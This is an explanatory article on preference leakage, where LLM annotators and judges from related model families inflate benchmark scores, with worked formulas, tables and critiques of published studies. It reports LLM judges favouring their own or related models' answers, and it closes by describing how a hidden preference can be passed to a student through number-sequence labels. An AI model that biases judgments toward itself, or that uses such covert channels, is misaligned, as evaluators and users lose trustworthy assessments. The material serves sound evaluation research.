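# Keeping preference annotators separate from benchmark judges in alignment research

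## What are annotators and judges, and how do they come to share a model family?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. People once supplied most of this data, but since about 2023 other language models have supplied much of it. Language models also score the finished assistants on many of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its users and developers intend.

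The annotator is the person or model that writes or labels the training data, and the student is the model that learns from that data. The judge is a language model that scores or compares the student's answers on a benchmark. When the annotator and the judge are the same model or closely related models, the student may pick up the annotator's style and layout, and the judge may favor them whether or not they improve the answers. Researchers call the resulting score inflation "preference leakage."

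### One student, from prompt to win rate

Zephyr-7B, a small chat model that the AI company Hugging Face released in October 2023, is a useful example because its makers documented every step. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) built it from Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that could continue text but had not been trained for conversation.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to imitate written answers by raising the probability that it would produce each answer when given the prompt. The answers came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. After a first run on the whole collection, the student capitalized words incorrectly and often opened its replies with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was about cleaning a car. Surface habits evidently pass easily from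 annotator to student. The team then filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues and trained again.

The next stage needed preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. These came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, Google's Bard and several versions of Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 then compared the four answers side by side, rating each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. The Zephyr team labelled the answer with the highest mean score "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, "rejected".

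GPT-4 wrote only a small part of the answers, but its scores determined which ones were preferred. There is some evidence that the scoring matters more than the writing. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared student models trained on UltraFeedback answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the pool, with GPT-4's scores used to pick the preferred answers each time, and found little difference in the students' performance.

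Zephyr learned from its pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y_w* and rejected answer *y_l*, training raises the quantity

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the student in training and π_SFT is a frozen copy of it from the end of the first stage. Each fraction measures how much more likely the student is to write that answer than the frozen copy is. Training pushes the first fraction up relative to the second, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. β (0.1 for Zephyr) controls how far the student drifts from the frozen copy. The formula uses the two answers and the label, but not GPT-4's written reasons.

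An older method with the same aim trains a separate reward model on preference pairs to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the student towards answers with high scores. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on a mixture of GPT-4's scores and human preference data. They also used it without further training the student, by sampling 16 answers from a chat model and keeping the one UltraRM rated highest. This raised the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 as judge, from 76.5% to 91.5%. Some of that gain is surely real, since UltraRM also predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 71% across four datasets. But a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's scores is also good at finding answers that GPT-4 rates highly, so the win rate alone cannot separate real improvement from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

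GPT-4 then graded each of Zephyr's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, it did pairwise judging, in which the judge receives an instruction and two answers, one from the student and one from a fixed baseline model, and picks the better answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the student's answer. Many benchmarks show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because order affects the verdict. In a test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time.

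Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2 Chat's 6.86, though Llama 2 Chat is ten times its size and was trained on large amounts of human feedback. Zephyr also won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. One OpenAI model wrote the answers for the first stage of training, another labelled the preference pairs, and GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues named GPT-4's known bias towards models distilled from it (trained on its outputs) as part of the main limitation of their study.

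### How GPT-4 came to fill both roles

Nobody planned for annotators and judges to share a model family. GPT-4 was the strongest model most researchers could use in 2023, human ratings were slow and expensive, and early evidence suggested that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A few months later, Cui and colleagues cited that work as one reason to think an advanced model could also serve as an annotator, supplying feedback for training.

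Cui and colleagues checked their results with other raters. On 266 pairs of answers, GPT-4 gave their main student an average win rate of 67.3%, a majority of three human raters gave it 64.3%, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, gave it 76.1%. These averages look reassuring, since the unrelated judge gave the highest, but GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed more on individual question sets. The human raters' figure was 15 points below GPT-4's on one of the three sets and 11 points above it on another.

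Other benchmarks also used GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both its new baseline and its judge, with a statistical correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reported that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But a ranking can match human votes closely overall and still overrate one group of models. According to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers warned that the corrected win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as using GPT-4 to compare answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of another GPT-4 version.

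*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the judges these benchmarks were released with. OpenAI has since withdrawn, or will soon withdraw, most of those judges.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 (two turns each) | GPT-4 | October 2026 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 2026 |
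| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | GPT-4.1 in the code, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | January 2027 (GPT-4.1) |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October 2026, both now past. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Benchmark maintainers can save the questions and baseline answers, but not a judge that runs only on a company's servers.

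Arena-Hard had already moved its official leaderboard to Google's Gemini 2.5 as judge, probably because GPT-4.1 seemed to favor models from its own family. *RLBFF* (2025) points out that the seven models GPT-4.1 ranked highest were all OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, while human voters on Chatbot Arena had them in 1st and 34th place. As judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated two OpenAI models above itself. GPT-4.1's disagreement with human voters is stronger evidence of bias than its top seven, since OpenAI's models could have earned those places.

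Open-weight judges, which anyone can download and keep, are the other replacement. Lushtaku and colleagues run all of these benchmarks with interchangeable judges and use Google's Gemma 4 31B for their own comparisons. Gemma matched human choices as well as the best closed model they tried, at about half the price. The agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the team reached only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 items by hand. Scores from this setup are not comparable with those on the old leaderboards, so a new student's result cannot be compared with Zephyr's published one.

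Both replacements come from Google, so students trained on data from Google's models are now the ones that need a closer look. GPT-4's labels are still used for training, even though GPT-4 has been replaced as a judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses a version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 pairs. Unlike Zephyr, a student trained on those pairs today and scored by a Gemini judge has an annotator and a judge from different developers.

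A benchmark judge can also become an annotator, when its verdicts are reused as preference labels. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that running GPT-4.1 as the judge several times on the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with identical answers and instructions, moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. This is a reason for caution, because such changes mostly average out in a leaderboard score but remain in the individual labels of a training set.

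### What makes two models related

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which an annotator and a judge can be connected.

The annotator and the judge can be the same model. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, a student model trained on those answers, and GPT-4o then judged the student. Zephyr nearly fits this description, but "GPT-4" referred to a series of dated versions, so two studies that both report using it may have used slightly different models.

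An annotator and a judge can be related by inheritance. A developer may fine-tune the annotator to make the judge, or train one of them on text that the other wrote. Li and colleagues tested this by training a Mistral model on a judge's answers, then training a second Mistral model on new answers written by the first. The judge still favoured the second model, even though that model was not trained on any of the judge's own text.

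The annotator and judge can also belong to the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, training data or earlier versions. For example, a study might use GPT-4o as the annotator and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Brand names are an unreliable guide to whether two models are related. Two models can share a brand and have rather little in common. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges of the same students, the measured favouritism fell by about two thirds. Closely related models can also have unrelated names. The UltraFeedback pool contains Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and UltraLM, which come from four different groups but are all built on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca and Vicuna were also trained on text by OpenAI's models, and both appear on leaderboards that GPT-4 judged. Hugging Face built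 Zephyr by training a Mistral model on text from GPT-3.5-Turbo and preferences from GPT-4.

It would be better to have a record of lineage across developers, showing which models each model was built from and which models' outputs it was trained on. Even a full record would leave some uncertainty. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that models from different developers learn from overlapping collections of text, so reserving one family for judging may not remove a bias entirely. Relatedness between models is probably a matter of degree.

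### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Preference leakage has two better-known neighbours, and Zephyr's published results can illustrate all three.

Data contamination means that the training data contains test questions, so a student model can score well by remembering them. UltraFeedback included all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and TruthfulQA is also one of the four multiple-choice tests on which Tunstall and colleagues reported Zephyr's results. Contamination doesn't involve a judge. Researchers can detect it by comparing the training prompts with the test questions, and fix it by using new questions.

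Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It could have affected GPT-4's grading of its own MT-Bench answers, which received 8.99, the highest score in Zephyr's comparison table. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and that Anthropic's Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models, so they did not conclude whether the judges had a self-preference. Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour the answers of related models. A plausible example is GPT-4.1's ranking, in which the top seven models were all from OpenAI. Both preferences can occur even if no student model learned from the judge.

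Preference leakage could affect Zephyr's own score of 7.34, because Zephyr may have learned from GPT-4's labels what GPT-4 rewards. This could happen even though GPT-4 did not write the answers it was grading, and even if Zephyr had never seen the questions. Li and colleagues define preference leakage as a student model getting a higher expected score from a judge related to its annotator than from an unrelated judge that is equally good at recognizing quality. Such an unrelated judge is hard to find in practice, because no two judges are equally good at everything. Neither using fresh test questions nor removing the judge's own model from the leaderboard helps, since the student carries what it has learned into every new answer. Addressing the problem requires knowing what the student was trained on, which most developers do not publish.

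## How much does a judge favour a model trained on its relative's answers?

In their study of preference leakage, Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had no equally capable, unrelated judge to compare against, so they trained student models on different annotators' answers and had each annotator judge its own student against another's. If a student picks up traits that its annotator rewards when judging, the two judges should disagree, each leaning towards its own student.

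### The experiment

Three models served as both annotators and judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, drawn at random from UltraFeedback. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train one student on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their annotator. They did this once with Mistral 7B and once with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the pretrained versions of both because chat-tuned versions might already have learned from some other model's answers, which would have blurred the comparison.

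The study then compared the students head to head on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, so a win rate here is a student's share of wins against another student rather than against the benchmark's usual baseline model. "The GPT-4o student" means the student trained on GPT-4o's answers, and likewise for the others.

### How the leakage score works

Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of annotator *i*. Li and colleagues define the preference leakage score (PLS) for a pair of annotator-judges as

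$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

$$\text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

Each fraction is the difference between a student's win rate under its own annotator and its average win rate under the two judges, divided by that average.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each ranked the Mistral student trained on its own answers first. The GPT-4o student won 55.1% of the comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge. These average 45.95%, and its win rate under GPT-4o was 19.9% higher than that average. The Gemini student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o. These average 54.05%, and its win rate under Gemini was 16.9% higher than that average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

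The judges could not declare ties on AlpacaEval, so one student's win rate is always 100% minus the other's. The formula then becomes much simpler. If *d* is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, and *m* is the average of those two win rates, then

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{d}{4m(1-m)}$$

When *m* is 50%, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap. In the example above, the gap between 55.1% and 36.8% is 18.3 percentage points, and the score is almost the same, at 18.4%. The score is noticeably larger than the gap when one student is clearly stronger. When *m* is 20%, a gap of 10 points gives a score of 15.6%.

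The score depends on the gap between two judges, so it can't show which of them is wrong. Suppose an accurate judge would give the GPT-4o student a win rate of *q*. GPT-4o favours its own student and reports *q* + *a*, while Gemini favours the other student and reports *q* − *b*. The gap is *a* + *b*, which doesn't depend on *q*. Two judges that are each biased by 9 points therefore produce the same score as one accurate judge and one biased by 18. The gap could also come from a difference in preference that is unrelated to training, for example if Gemini favours short answers and the Gemini student happens to write them.

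### Large scores for some pairs and none for others

The main experiment covered three pairs of annotator-judges, and Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth annotator-judge. The table gives their scores and, in one column, the main experiment's Arena-Hard scores recalculated from the published verdicts.

| Student | Annotator-judges | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, ties split evenly | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Published average |
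|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 17.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 5.9% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini and Claude | 16.5% | | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Claude | −4.4% | | −2.6% | −3.5% |
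| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 25.6% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Claude | 13.0% | | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemini and Claude | 18.5% | | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Claude | 0.0% | | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The extra column is there because judges can declare ties on Arena-Hard, and the published score counts only wins. When a third or more of the verdicts are ties, as they often were here, win rates are low, so the same gap between judges is proportionally larger. In the comparison of the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, GPT-4o gave its own student 38.4% wins and 34.6% ties, while Gemini gave that student 18.2% wins and 39.8% ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides puts the GPT-4o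 student at 55.7% under GPT-4o and 38.1% under Gemini. That leaves a gap of 17.6 points and a score of 17.7%, well below the published 28.7%.

Li and colleagues noticed that scores were generally higher on Arena-Hard and suggested its harder prompts or its mix of question types might be the reason. The ties are a simpler explanation. Over the six comparisons in the main experiment, splitting the ties lowers Arena-Hard's average score from 17% to 13%, which is also the average on AlpacaEval. The published Arena-Hard scores, and the averages that include them, probably overstate the effect when read as percentage points, so the AlpacaEval scores are a safer guide to its size.

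GPT-4o and Gemini disagree a lot about each other's students with either way of counting. The team resampled the 500 Arena-Hard prompts 10,000 times to test whether each score in the main experiment was reliably above zero. All four scores that involved Gemini were, but neither of the scores for GPT-4o and Llama was. One of the Gemini scores, for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini, appears as 7.4% in this test but 13.1% in the main results.

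Some pairs of judges showed no measurable leakage. GPT-4o and Llama nearly agreed, even though each had written the training data for one of the students being compared, just as GPT-4o and Gemini had in their comparisons. Llama and Claude also agreed. Using one model as both annotator and judge therefore does not reliably produce a gap, so neither 18% nor 28% can be subtracted from a win rate as a standard correction.

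### Which judge was leaning?

The team also had three trained people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote on each. The table shows the first-named student's win rate according to each judge and the human majority.

| Students compared | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o student against Gemini student | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
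| GPT-4o student against Llama student | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama student against Gemini student | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

Gemini rated its own student 13 points higher than people did in one comparison and 19 points higher in the other. GPT-4o rated its own student 5 or 6 points higher in each. Llama rated its student 3 points higher against the Gemini student, but 10 points lower against the GPT-4o student. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

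This accounts for much of the pattern in the scores. The three Gemini pairs have large scores partly because Gemini leaned heavily towards its own student. GPT-4o and Llama seem to agree because GPT-4o leaned a little towards its own student and Llama leaned away from its own. The score adds the two leans together, so a score near zero may hide two errors that cancel. Gemini's lean doesn't explain every large score, because GPT-4o and Claude, a pair with no human votes, also scored 10% to 12%.

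Each human win rate is based on 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so only Gemini's leans are large enough to stand out. Judges also differed from the human vote when neither student was theirs. Llama was 4 points off on the comparison between the GPT-4o and Gemini students, GPT-4o was 10 points off on Llama against Gemini, and Gemini was 14 points off on GPT-4o against Llama. These errors average about 9 points, as large as the related judges' average lean. The evidence for leakage therefore comes more from the direction of the errors than from their size. In five out of six cases, a judge with a student in the comparison erred in that student's favour.

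### Closer relatives, larger scores

Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judges were related to the annotators.

| Relation between annotator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
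| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, where a first student wrote the training data for a second, the extra step barely weakened the effect. On AlpacaEval, the scores were higher than when students learned from the judges directly, though the differences are small enough to be noise. Replacing the prompts for the second round of training made no clear difference either, so what the second student inherits is evidently not tied to particular questions. This complicates tracking lineage, because a project could download a dataset written by an obscure open model without knowing that the model had learned from GPT-4o.

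*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied open models fine-tuned on GPT-4's data to serve as cheap judges. These judges preferred GPT-4's answers far more often than those answers were better. This is a related effect, because the answers came from GPT-4 itself rather than from a model trained on its answers, but it suggests that a judge can also inherit a preference from the annotator that supplied its training data.

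Switching to a different judge from the same developer reduced the score more, to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. This could be read as bias declining smoothly as the models become less closely related, and Li and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training data explain the lowest figure.

However, the older judges were also weaker. A judge that often can't tell which answer is better gives both students close to 50%, and two such judges will show a small gap whatever their biases. Some of the fall to 2.8% could come from this noise. The fall to 8.9% is more convincing, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were strong models when they came out. But all five rows use the same pair of annotators and the same student model. Part of the drop may also be due to Gemini 1.5 Pro being a better judge, given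 how far Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned in the human comparison.

### What makes the score larger or smaller

Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with 13 students of different sizes. The average score fell from 26.8% to 23.4% between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen 3. The Qwen 2.5 scores were less orderly, with a peak of 35.4% at 3 billion parameters and 27.9% at 14 billion. The team suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format, while larger ones also learn the content, but they did not test this. The trend is mild, and it matters more that all 13 students scored above 23%.

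**The share of the annotator's data.** Few real projects train on one annotator's answers alone, so the team kept the training set at 30,000 examples and set the annotator's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The rest were either human-written examples or UltraFeedback answers from many models. The score rose with the annotator's share, and the team found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. The UltraFeedback answers weren't an entirely neutral filler, because the pool of models behind them included GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which are relatives of the two judges.

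**The training method.** All the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning. DPO on the annotators' preference labels gave a much lower average score of 5.2%. The team also put four of the annotator's answers in a student's prompt, without training it on them. The score was −2.7%, so a few examples were not enough to produce the effect.

**The type of question.** The paper contradicts itself here. Li and colleagues first state that subjective questions lead to more leakage, then end the same passage by attributing more of it to objective ones. Their figure settles what they measured, after GPT-4o had sorted the questions into types:

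| Question type | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Other | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

Mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, has by far the lowest score, which supports the "subjective" reading. But programming has the highest, and it is hard to call programming more subjective than writing or everyday advice. The team counts it as subjective because a programming question can have several good answers. A more accurate explanation may be that leakage is low where a judge can easily check the result. Code can be checked by running it, but these judges only read it.

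The team also sorted the judges' written reasons by the quality they mentioned. Scores showed no real pattern across these qualities. They ranged only from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness, and factuality, at 29.2%, scored higher than clarity and richness.

**The judge's instructions.** When the team reworded the judging prompts, the GPT-4o and Gemini score went from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval, but from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard. The pairs that had shown a clear effect still did, and the GPT-4o and Llama score stayed close to zero. Since wording alone moved one Arena-Hard score by 10 percentage points, small differences between scores on that benchmark, including some of those above, may not mean much.

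With Chinese training data, Chinese versions of both benchmarks and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 student, the GPT-4o and Gemini score averaged 32.1%, against 25.7% in English. The score was lower in Chinese than in English on AlpacaEval (12.3% against 17.4%) but higher on Arena-Hard (51.8% against 33.9%). Leakage also occurs in Chinese, but these figures don't establish that it is worse than in English.

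### Evidence from a public leaderboard

These results all come from student models built for the experiments. To see whether leakage also affects public rankings, Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The three sizes of Vicuna, which learned from OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Preview, the AlpacaEval judge, ranked one place higher. They concluded that preference leakage distorts the leaderboard even more than self-preference does.

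There are too few data to support that conclusion. The average of 1.33 places comes from three models that rose four places in total, and if they had risen three, the two effects would have been equal. The figure for self-preference comes from a single model, which had little room to rise because it was already one of the strongest on the list.

It is also unclear whether a shift of 1.33 places is unusual. If the 0.98 rank correlation that AlpacaEval's developers reported also held for these 41 models, the typical shift (the root mean square) across all of them, including those with no connection to GPT-4, would be about 2.4 places. Vicuna rose, as would be expected from leakage, but ordinary disagreement between the two rankings could explain the rise. A better test would compare all the listed models that learned from OpenAI's models with all those that did not, as far as this is known.

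### Do newer models show the same effect?

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 all date from 2024, and current models are much more capable. No published study seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, though there is newer evidence on parts of it.

Recent judges still score their own answers higher than another judge does. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of automatically generated teaching material, Gemini 3.0 Pro gave its own work an average of 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave that work 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8%, which was 20.6 points more than Gemini gave it. GPT-5 therefore ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked it last. The two judges differed by only 2.4 points on the work of a third model, Kimi K2.5, so the gaps do not come from one judge being stricter in general. *EduIllustrate* interprets them as a stronger self-preference in GPT-5. But this is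 again a gap between two judges, and it would look the same if Gemini were too harsh on GPT-5.

Newer models also favour their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank unlabelled answers to medical questions. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but one of the two was always the judge's own, so some of the gap may be self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never let a judge see its own answers, and still found that open-weight judges favoured their relatives.

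*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, has the most careful measure of the three. It takes a judge's preference for a related model, subtracts the preference of human raters, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. Using human ratings addresses the main weakness of the leakage score, since they give some indication of which judge is wrong. The result was positive for most pairs of related models.

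By contrast, *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, found that dropping judges from the same company as the model under test made no difference to the results. However, its panel already mixed judges from several companies, so a single biased judge would have had little influence.

These studies suggest that today's judges still favour answers from related models. None of the studies trained a student, though, so they don't show whether today's students pick up enough of an annotator's habits to benefit. Only one small study comes close to testing this.

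DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a coach for dental hygiene trainees. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and the team fine-tuned two small models, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were among the judges that scored the fine-tuned models on seven measures, such as correctness and safety. If a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's text, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as the training set grows, for both models.

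DeShong and colleagues found no support for a bias towards the source of the training data. Across the seven measures and two students, nine of the 14 changes were distinguishable from zero, three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction. No measure showed the predicted change in both students. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's scores rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen student and fell by 0.053 for the Granite student.

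This is weak evidence against leakage, because the test could easily have missed it. Li and colleagues varied the annotator's share of the training data, whereas here every student learned from Claude alone and only the amount of data changed. A thousand examples may already be enough to teach a small model Claude's style, and a constant preference for that style would not grow with the training set. The judges also used Claude's feedback as the reference answer for correctness and completeness, so every judge rewarded some resemblance to Claude on those two measures. The annotator and the judge were different versions of Claude Sonnet, which is closer to the "same family" rows above, where the effect was smaller. Training a second set of students on GPT-6.1 Sol's feedback for the same scenarios would have made the result directly comparable with the original experiment.

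## Do preference labels alone pass on the annotator's preferences?

An annotator can shape a student model by writing answers or by labelling answers that others wrote. An answer of several hundred words directly exposes the student to the annotator's phrasing, layout and habits. A label only marks which of two answers is better, so it carries at most one bit of information. The labels for the roughly 61,000 pairs in a common version of UltraFeedback would fit in eight kilobytes, about three pages of plain text.

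Labels alone can pass on some of an annotator's preferences. The effect seems small after one round of ordinary labelling, but can become large when a model scores the student's answers throughout training.

### Answers, labels and examples in the prompt

The table shows the preference leakage scores that Li and colleagues found on each benchmark when a Mistral 7B student learned from GPT-4o and Gemini in three ways.

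| What the student received | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's answers, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Annotator's labels, through direct preference optimization (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the annotator's answers, in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The DPO score of 2.7% on AlpacaEval is hard to distinguish from zero. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and if the two judges disagreed on three in ten of them, the gap between their win rates would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The Arena-Hard score is higher, but ties inflate scores on that benchmark. The score for examples in the prompt is also small enough to be noise.

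The fall from 23.6% to 5.2% doesn't isolate the difference between answers and labels, because the starting model, the training method and the authorship of the answers all changed at once. The SFT students started from the pretrained Mistral model, so they learned how to hold a conversation entirely from their annotator. For DPO, the team first fine-tuned Mistral on answers from three collections that they describe as human-written (OASST, LIMA and MOSS), then sampled two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and asked each annotator to choose the better one. It is unclear from the paper who wrote those two answers. The newly tuned student probably did, but they could also have come with UltraFeedback.

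The two sets of labels were probably also much alike, since both annotators had the same instructions to solve the problem themselves first, consider correctness and helpfulness, and ignore length. The two SFT students learned from entirely different text, but if the annotators agreed on, say, three pairs in four, the training data of the two DPO students differed only in a quarter of the labels. Students with such similar training will get similar scores from any judge.

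Li and colleagues point instead to earlier findings that models memorize less from pairwise training than from fine-tuning. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, since the pairs contained little or no annotator-written text to memorize. A fairer test would start every student from the same human-tuned model and add a DPO condition in which the annotators write the preferred answers.

### A preference hidden in number sequences

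Ordinary answers differ in style and quality, which makes it hard to see what the labels alone contribute. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using answers that contain only numbers. The annotator (called a judge in the paper) and the student were two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The student received prompts such as one asking it to extend "796, 689, 494" by up to ten numbers, and wrote five sequences for each prompt.

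The annotator processed every sequence under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. One was neutral, and the other told the annotator that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The team did not ask which sequence it preferred. They calculated how probable each sequence was under each system prompt. For a prompt *p*, a system prompt *σ* and a sequence made up of the tokens *t₁* to *t_K* (the small pieces into which a model divides text), the log-likelihood is

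$$s(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, \sigma, p)$$

and the preference score is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta s = s(\sigma_{\text{biased}}) - s(\sigma_{\text{neutral}})$$

Of the five sequences, the one with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. A sequence is therefore preferred if "loving cats" makes the annotator more likely to produce it, although none of the numbers refer to cats.

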